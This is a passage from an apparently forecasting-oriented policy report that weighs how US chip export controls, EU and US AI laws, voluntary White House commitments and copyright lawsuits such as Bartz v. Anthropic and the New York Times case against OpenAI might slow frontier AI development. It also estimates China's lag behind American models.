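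Companies have some of the missing evidence. They know how much their research slows when a team loses half its chips, which would show whether the square root is right. They also know how much compute they use on failed experiments, and Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to learn the amount. Outsiders can track chip orders more easily, because public companies report their capital expenditure every quarter. If companies kept to their spending plans through a pause of six months or more, most of the overhang argument would still hold. If they cut those plans within two or three quarters, the pause would probably delay advanced AI by at least as long as it lasted.

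## US chip export controls and whether a brake only changes who leads

The overhang argument assumes that companies can keep buying chips while they hold back training. Since October 2022 the US government has used export controls to try to stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips. These controls are the main example of one country slowing another's AI. They also matter for slowing AI at home, because opponents of an American slowdown often say that slowing one country only changes who leads. Whether they are right depends on how far ahead the United States is, and why.

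### How the rules changed

A company needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, to sell a controlled product to China. For the most advanced products the bureau applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it will almost always refuse. The October 2022 rules covered fast AI chips, the machines that make advanced chips, and the help Americans could give to China's advanced chip factories. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay, describes the rules as the defensive half of a strategy that also aimed to help American companies reach AGI first.

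The rules defined a restricted chip by its speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, slowed the data links on its best chip and sold it in China as the H800. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-link test, which ended sales of the H800, and required licenses for sales to Chinese-owned companies in any country. It also blacklisted two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 companies in all, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia responded with the H20, a slower chip that stayed under the new limit. In December 2024 the bureau also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor.

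In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips and the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Trump administration declined to enforce it, though the 2023 export rules still applied.

President Trump's policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration required a license for the H20, which stopped sales. In July it told Nvidia it would grant the licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell the much faster H200, in return for a 25 percent share.

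The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on the bureau's measure of processing performance, up from a limit of 4,800 in 2023. The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800. Nvidia's newest chips remain off limits. Sellers may ship China at most half as many units of a chip as they ship to American customers, and they must show that the exports won't delay American orders. In 2026 the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

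### Ways around the rules

Chinese companies can legally stockpile chips before a rule takes effect. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its best-known models on H800s, which Nvidia could sell in China until the 2023 rules.

Chinese companies can also buy smuggled chips. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade. The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Its former head reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). All private investment in Chinese AI in 2025 came to $12.4 billion, so one large smuggling operation could matter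 a great deal.

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could still rent time on one in another country, because the rules controlled where chips went, not who used them remotely. A rule issued on November 16 aims to stop this by requiring data centers abroad that serve companies from China and certain other countries to identify their end users. Exporters also now need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

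Enforcement also depends on diplomacy. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but in November 2026 the Treasury secretary complained that the department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. ABC News reported that Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

### What the controls did to China's supply of compute

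In May 2025, China had about 15 percent of the total performance of the large AI computing clusters in Epoch AI's database, and the United States had about 75 percent. The database covers only a minority of the world's clusters, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide theirs. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it closed the remaining loopholes.

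China's own chips have not filled the gap. An analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, also cited by Anthropic, projects that the chips Huawei makes will have 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. That share could fall even if Huawei's output grew quickly, as long as Nvidia's grew faster. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, but it also leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Chinese factories lack the most advanced chipmaking machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and they can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale.

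Brookings blames both export controls and limited capital for the compute shortage at Chinese AI companies, so some of the shortage would exist without the controls. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's, according to The Next Web (2026). Chinese executives still complain mainly about chips. Anthropic quotes one at a large cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

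### How far behind Chinese models are

On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every frontier model from 2023 to late 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI also found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so this figure is a rough guide to China's lag. It also depends on the method used, since the gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

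The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks, including two that developers had not been able to train on. It used a statistical method from school testing to estimate both the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question. V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which put it about eight months behind the frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose itself suggested a lag of about two months.

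The choice of test explains much of that difference. On one mathematics exam, V4 scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and private tests are harder to prepare for, so its estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's.

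In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came third on one widely used index, according to the newsletter Interconnects. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that America's lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. But K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

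| Estimate | What it compares | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models on a combined index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open and closed models on the same index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | 8 months |
| DeepSeek, April 2026 | The same model on tests DeepSeek chose | 2 months |
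| Amodei, September 2026 | His own judgment | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October. These figures don't convert into months, since a gap of a few points can mean much more on a hard test than on an easy one.

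All the estimates in the table are for released models, and American companies hold back some of their best ones, so the real lag is probably longer. About seven months is a reasonable working figure. A model seven months behind has about a quarter of the leader's time horizon now that horizons double every 3.6 months, compared with half when they doubled every seven months.

### DeepSeek as evidence

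In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model. The company said that the final training run of R1's base model had cost less than $6 million. Many people concluded that export controls had failed, or even backfired by forcing Chinese companies to be efficient. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day.

R1 was less of a break from the trend than it seemed. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 4 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of what GPT-4 took in 2023. Barnett cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year. At that rate, by R1's release 22 months after GPT-4's, a company could match GPT-4 with about a seventh of the compute. DeepSeek used somewhat more than that and got a better model. Interconnects attributes R1's success mainly to DeepSeek turning to reasoning models sooner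 than many American companies did.

R1 is also weak evidence about strict controls because DeepSeek trained it on H800s, which a gap in the first version of the rules allowed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. R1 does show that a talented team with limited chips can stay within months of the frontier. A fair test of the controls would compare that result with how well the same team would have done with as many chips as OpenAI, which nobody can observe.

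### The accusation of distillation

Chinese companies may also have stayed close through distillation, which means training their own models on an American model's answers. This lets them benefit from the American model's training without paying for the experiments behind it.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale". Some analysts doubt that distillation fully explains the narrowing gap (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). Even Anthropic, which wants the US government to disrupt distillation, credits the talent of Chinese researchers and loopholes in the chip rules as well.

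Distillation is a common technique and isn't itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Both companies have a commercial interest in the accusation. Kimi K3's results suggest that distillation explains only part of its performance. The model did well on many tests soon after American models did but poorly on some of the hardest, which is what one would expect if its developer copied a good deal but also had to do much of the work itself.

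American companies can limit distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, and officials can help by tightening chip rules. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) expects the two measures together to leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Anthropic thinks such measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

### When a brake changes who leads

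Amodei told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the objection that China would jump ahead if only the United States slowed down is "absolutely correct". He proposed using export controls to build a lead and then using part of it for safety, for example six months of a two-year lead.

The size of the US lead does not show how long it would last. A steady seven-month lag means Chinese companies have been advancing as fast as American ones, but they may have done so partly by following the American companies. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish the abilities China develops with its own chips, talent and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. They argue that the important question is what the gap would be if the United States slowed down.

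In this simple calculation, Chinese models are seven months behind when every American company stops. Chinese companies then advance at a constant fraction of the earlier American speed, both before and after they reach the frontier. The last three columns give the delay to the world's frontier when American companies start again.

| Chinese speed without American models to learn from | China takes the lead after | 6-month stop | 12-month stop | 24-month stop |
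|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the American speed | 7 months | 6 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half | 14 months | 6 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| 30 percent | 23 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

The objection is closest to being right in the top row, but even there the world's frontier is delayed by seven months before China takes the lead. In the other rows, a long American stop delays advanced AI whether or not China ends up in front. Gan's model, in which a follower takes 12 months to close a six-month gap, is close to the middle row. The bottom row follows from the square-root rule for a country with an eleventh of the compute, if it is otherwise as good at research.

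Several things could move China toward the top row. Its government could spend heavily on AI, or its companies could move chips from serving customers to research. If American companies stopped training new models but kept releasing ones they already had, Chinese companies could keep distilling those until they caught up. A Chinese company that stole the weights of the best American model would catch up in a day, and the frontier would then advance at whatever speed China could manage. A stop of a few months would leave the United States ahead in every row, but an American ban lasting several years probably would not.

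For someone worried about an authoritarian government getting advanced AI first, the change of leader may matter more than the delay.

### Did the controls delay the frontier?

Export controls slow the country that is behind, so they could have delayed frontier AI only if China would otherwise have overtaken the United States, or if American companies had lost Chinese research they needed. Neither seems likely so far, given that China trails by seven months and companies such as DeepSeek still publish their methods.

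The controls may even have slightly sped up frontier AI. Before 2022, China bought roughly a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data center products. If Chinese companies would otherwise have taken a quarter of a fixed supply, everyone else has had a third more chips as a result. With compute growing fivefold a year, that equals about two months of growth. The real figure is probably smaller, since Chinese companies bought many chips anyway and Nvidia might have made more chips if it had had more customers. The bureau's conditions for selling the H200 reflect this trade-off by forbidding exports that would take factory capacity from American customers.

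Critics also worry that the controls push China to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. Anthropic replies that China's large state chip programs began years before the controls, and cites a Chinese cloud executive who dismissed the idea that imports would slow progress toward self-sufficiency. But the controls give Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia, and the Chinese regulators who discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip evidently thought that buying American chips would hold back their own industry.

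The controls have probably made China's chip industry grow faster while leaving the country with less compute for now. Which effect matters more depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives in 2027, Huawei's output will still be a few percent of Nvidia's, and the shortage will matter more. If it takes until the late 2030s, China may have had time to build the chipmaking machines it now lacks, and the controls could shorten the American lead they were meant to preserve.

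## AI laws in the European Union and the United States

The AI laws that bind the leading companies are mostly milder than export controls, which limit what companies in another country can buy. They require a company to assess its models' risks, publish some of what it finds and report accidents, and they apply mainly once it sells a model. European law has kept some AI products off the market for months, but so far there is no sign that any of these laws has slowed the development of the most advanced AI.

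### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the European Union, wherever it is based. Its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, mostly apply to companies that build products on top of AI models. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

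The rules for makers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, matter more for how soon advanced AI arrives. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can do a wide range of tasks. The maker of such a model must document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Stricter duties begin at 10^25 training operations, where the law presumes a "systemic risk". Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or expecting to, according to the trade publication PPC Land. They must also assess and reduce serious risks and protect the model from theft. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 passed this threshold in 2023, so these duties almost certainly apply to today's frontier models. Most of the big developers have signed a code of practice that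 explains how to comply, but Meta refused.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office can first demand documents, then test a model itself, with access to source code if necessary, and finally order a company to fix a problem or withdraw the model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that oversees the riskiest models is small, and the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff by 2030.

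### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. The AI Office asked both companies for details in October. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

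Both incidents happened during testing, so the law may not cover them. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, reads this as excluding pretraining and later training as well. According to the Commission's guidelines, however, a model's life cycle begins with its large pretraining run, and the duties cover the whole cycle. The two readings can both be right if a company that sells a model must answer for how it managed the risks from the start of training, while a model that nobody sells or uses stays outside the law.

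If the Commission wins this argument, European law could affect how companies run their internal research. The Commission could accept binding promises from OpenAI and Anthropic about how they contain models during tests, and close the cases without a fine. That would take time. When the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but issued no fines in the first year. OpenAI's decision to stop training after the incidents has already delayed the company longer than the Commission is likely to before 2028.

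### State laws and the fight over preemption

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

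New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that ban before signing the act in December 2025. Illinois passed its own transparency law in 2026.

The Trump administration wants federal law to override state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and in December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A bipartisan draft bill from around the start of June 2026 would override some state laws for a limited time.

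Abolishing SB 53 and the RAISE Act would spare AI companies some paperwork but hardly change when advanced AI arrives. Federal preemption matters more for the future state laws it would block. A state could pass a licensing law faster than Congress could, and because most leading American AI companies are based in California, a law there could slow much of frontier AI development.

### Voluntary rules in Washington

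Trump was due to sign an order on vetting frontier models on May 21, 2026, but postponed it because he worried it might weaken America's technological lead. On June 2 he signed a narrower version, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to be covered. Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other "trusted partners", so the public could wait more than 30 days for it. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Officials finished the testing plan in August and exempted cheaper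 open models, but they had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Ten days after the order, the government used much stronger powers, which led to an 18-day shutdown of two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government invoked export control law to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model, and the company had to disable both for everyone to comply. The directive therefore took Anthropic's best publicly released models away from some of the people who build the next ones. That can't have slowed research much in 18 days, but a ban lasting months would slow it directly, and the government could impose one without a new law.

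Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The accord had no dates until December, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
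|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The promises are voluntary, set no deadline for the auditors to finish, and do not limit training. They could still matter later, because a government that wanted to restrict training would need auditors who already knew the companies well. The White House is also considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

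### What the laws have delayed

The clearest delays are to products in Europe.

| Product | Delay | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Offline for about 4 weeks | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | About 4 months after the US | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones, 2024 to 2025 | About 5 months after the US | Competition |
| Meta's AI assistant, 2023 to 2025 | About 18 months after the US | Data protection |

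None of these delays came from the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun. In each case the company had already trained the model. Only Meta's case also restricted training data, because an Irish regulator asked the company in June 2024 not to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta waited about a year before using those posts and kept training models on other data.

Complying with the AI laws is also cheap for a frontier company. The Commission estimated in 2021 that a high-risk system costing €170,000 to build would cost another €9,000 to €14,500 to bring into compliance, or 5 to 9 percent. A frontier developer's paperwork doesn't grow in proportion to its training runs. Judging by its revenue and operating loss, OpenAI spent about $19 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If it employed 100 people on compliance at $1 million each per year, their annual cost would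 equal about half a day of its spending. At that quarter's rate of revenue, the largest AI Act fine would be about $800 million, or four days of spending, and California's maximum penalty for one violation would equal about seven minutes of spending.

Nobody appears to have compared frontier progress before and after one of these rules took effect. The doubling time of time horizons roughly halved while the laws were coming into force, so a simple comparison shows no slowdown, but progress might have been even faster without them. A proper study would need a group of similar companies not subject to the rules, but the AI Act covers everyone who sells in Europe, and Chinese companies face a chip shortage that would distort the comparison.

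A rule that delayed frontier AI by a month would shorten time horizons by about 18 percent on any given date, which is well within the error in the measured horizons. The evidence can rule out a delay of a year, but not one of a few weeks.

### The data protection precedent

Among the cases economists have measured, the closest to AI regulation is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. After GDPR took effect, European ventures closed 17.6 percent fewer deals and raised 39.6 percent less per deal, relative to American ventures. The study covered only the first few months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. If some investors moved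 their money from Europe to America, the comparison also counts that money twice, as a loss in Europe and a gain in America.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect, and the number of new apps each quarter fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, but the economists estimate that the law cut the value consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run, because nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed.

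*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. Two years after GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing. If an AI law caused a one-time 15 percent cut in frontier companies' compute, which now grows fivefold a year, about five weeks of growth would make up for it.

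Even that estimate is probably too high for the laws now in force. GDPR regulated personal data, which nearly every app and website used, and it hit small companies hardest because a startup with five employees can't easily spare one for compliance, while OpenAI can spare a hundred. The AI Act might well hold back European startups in the same way, but that would barely change a forecast of when the first company reaches the Automated Coder milestone, because the companies in contention are American or Chinese.

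### Which laws would slow training

A law that applies only at release lets a company keep training, but it can slow research by reducing the company's income. The effect depends on how long approval takes. Suppose that OpenAI's 18 percent revenue growth in the second quarter of 2026 came entirely from better models, and that a regulator delayed each model by a month. Revenue would then be about 5 percent lower than without the delay. If research compute fell by the same percentage, research would slow by less than 3 percent under the square-root rule. With a six-month delay, revenue would be 28 percent lower and research about 15 percent slower. These figures are closer to a maximum, because investors might cover the shortfall and the chips that would have served customers could be used for research.

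The vetting plan is voluntary and falls at the short end of that range. A mandatory version modeled on aircraft or drug approval would fall at the long end. It could also make investors less willing to fund a training run, because the company might not be allowed to sell the result.

Other laws would regulate training itself. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut a model down before they began training it, but the governor vetoed it. A licensing law would go further and forbid large training runs without a regulator's approval, much as the US requires permits for reactors. If the regulator were slow or refused, frontier development could stop. A limit on training compute would turn the AI Act's 10^25 threshold, which now only triggers duties, into a maximum. Barnett's study of compute caps suggests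 that companies could still find many better methods under such a limit. A waiting period before new models could be used for AI research, like the one Amodei proposes, would restrict the activity that forecasters think now drives much of the speedup.

### The dispute over current law

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in 2025 that the EU's code of practice would throttle frontier AI in Europe. Trump's June order also credits America's lead partly to his removal of the previous administration's rules. Anthropic, which generally supports regulation, made a similar complaint about the June directive, arguing that if the government recalled every model with a flaw as narrow as Fable 5's, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments" at frontier companies.

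These complaints are mostly about the release of AI systems. The GDPR studies and the product delays give some support to Kaplan's complaint, which is also about Europe, but they don't show that the world's best models are less capable than they would have been without regulation.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says he thinks governments' early actions are at least a year behind the technology. He supported the state transparency laws but no longer considers them enough. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers, including automated AI research, and he wants the government to be able to block a model that fails. Christoph worries that the EU's rules may lead companies to produce paperwork that satisfies the law but reveals little about safety.

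Amodei and Christoph have the stronger argument about the frontier. The June directive, the strictest measure any government has taken, did not restrict training. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 30 percent chance that regulation delays AI past 2043 therefore depends almost entirely on laws that nobody has passed. Congress could pass one after a serious accident, but if the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, Congress would have to act much faster than the EU did. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models more than five years later.

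## Copyright lawsuits and limits on training data

Authors and publishers could sue AI companies under existing copyright law without waiting for new legislation. By March 27, 2026, they had filed 97 suits in the United States, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026). Unlike most AI laws now in force, a copyright suit can challenge how a model was trained, and a company that loses may have to pay for every work it copied.

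The American cases mostly depend on fair use, a rule that lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later became concerned about the legal risk, and from 2024 it bought millions of printed books, many of them secondhand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Three authors sued. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on fair use in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (June 2025) and reached different conclusions for different copies.

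Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use. He compared it to a person reading widely and then writing something new, and noted that the authors had not claimed that Claude reproduced their books for users. The authors also said they were losing a market for training licenses. Alsup accepted that such a market could develop, but held that copyright law did not entitle them to it. He ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use too, because each scan replaced a printed copy that Anthropic destroyed.

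Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic could have bought the books, and it kept the files after deciding not to train on them. Alsup ordered a trial on damages.

The ruling is generous to companies that want to train on books. They have to obtain a copy of each book lawfully, but for many books a used paperback is enough.

### What the settlement cost

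Anthropic settled before the trial for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval in July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) lists 482,460 books, so Anthropic is paying about $3,100 for each. The settlement left out duplicates and books whose owners had not registered the copyright in time, and the average over all the pirated copies is about $214 each.

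American law lets a court award up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement. At that maximum, damages for the listed books would have been $72 billion, which helps explain why Anthropic settled after the court had ruled in its favor on training.

Alsup put Anthropic's revenue at over $1 billion a year. By August 2025, when the two sides agreed on terms, Anthropic said it was earning more than $5 billion a year, so the settlement cost it less than four months of revenue at that rate. The company doesn't publish its training budget, but Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so $1.5 billion would have paid for dozens of such runs. Final training runs are only a small part of research costs, though, and Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025. It is also paying the settlement in installments that run to September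 2027, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The settlement can't have slowed the company much, since Anthropic was at or near the frontier a year later.

The settlement also did not affect Anthropic's models. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but it told the court that it had not trained any of its commercial models on the two pirate libraries in question. Some authors wanted the models deleted, but the judge said this went beyond the settlement.

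Anthropic's copyright settlement gives the company little protection against future claims, because it does not cover text its models generate or anything the company has done since August 25, 2025. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits.

### Rulings that point other ways

Two days after Alsup's decision, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, ruled for Meta in Kadrey v. Meta. But he wrote that training on protected books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. Meta won because the plaintiffs' lawyers had not assembled evidence of that harm. Alsup had dismissed the same worry, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarizes Chhabria's view as "usually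 not fair use".

The first appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the AI company. Ross Intelligence used summaries of legal points from Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters, to train its own legal search tool. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

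Madigan (2026), who speaks for rights holders in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the ruling as a warning to chatbot makers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong to protect the summaries at all. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, points out that the case differs a good deal from those against the frontier companies, since Ross's tool did not generate text and the summaries involved little creativity. The ruling is most dangerous for AI products that replace the material they learned from. A chatbot that summarizes the news might be one, but an AI that writes software does not compete with the novels it was trained on.

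Courts in Europe have split over whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, in its case against OpenAI. The judges found that ChatGPT's models had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs and therefore contained unlawful copies. A week earlier the High Court in London had ruled that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, did not contain copies of its training images. The photo agency Getty Images had alleged that the model was built from its pictures, but it dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain.

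### The New York Times against OpenAI

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers have joined the case. On September 4, 2026, both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. PPC Land reports that OpenAI searched 20 million chat logs and found 24, or about one in 830,000, in which ChatGPT reproduced an article word for word. The publishers stressed the 10.8 million articles they say the companies took. They argued in an October 23 brief that neither training on articles nor having ChatGPT fetch them to answer questions is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

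The Trump administration filed in support of OpenAI (The New Indian Express, 2026, *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit*). The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took neither side, telling the court that the training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A ruling along those lines would cost OpenAI money but would not change how it builds models. Judge Stein had not ruled by early November.

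The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), which has represented OpenAI, sees judges converging on the view that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, meaning that it uses copyrighted works for a very different purpose from the original. This favors a finding of fair use. The firm did not expect final answers in 2026.

### Sites that block AI crawlers

Publishers can also keep their text from AI companies without going to court. A website can post a file called robots.txt that asks particular crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away.

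In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, audited the sites behind three widely used collections of training text. Between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers grew from almost nothing to cover more than 5 percent of the text, and more than a quarter of the text from the best-maintained sites. *terms.txt* (2026) repeats those figures and notes that the restrictions are weak because nothing forces a crawler to obey them.

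Blocking has since spread. In August and September 2025, 10.6 percent of the million most popular websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, and 9.1 percent fully blocked Anthropic's, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025). Among the thousand most popular sites, 25.2 percent blocked OpenAI's. These figures are shares of sites, while the 2024 figures are shares of text, so the two are not directly comparable.

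Some sites now use detection software to block unwanted bots. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) tested ordinary automated browsers on 10,000 websites and found that 7 to 15 percent blocked them, depending on the browser's settings. The results show how common these defenses are, but not how often they stop OpenAI's or Google's crawlers.

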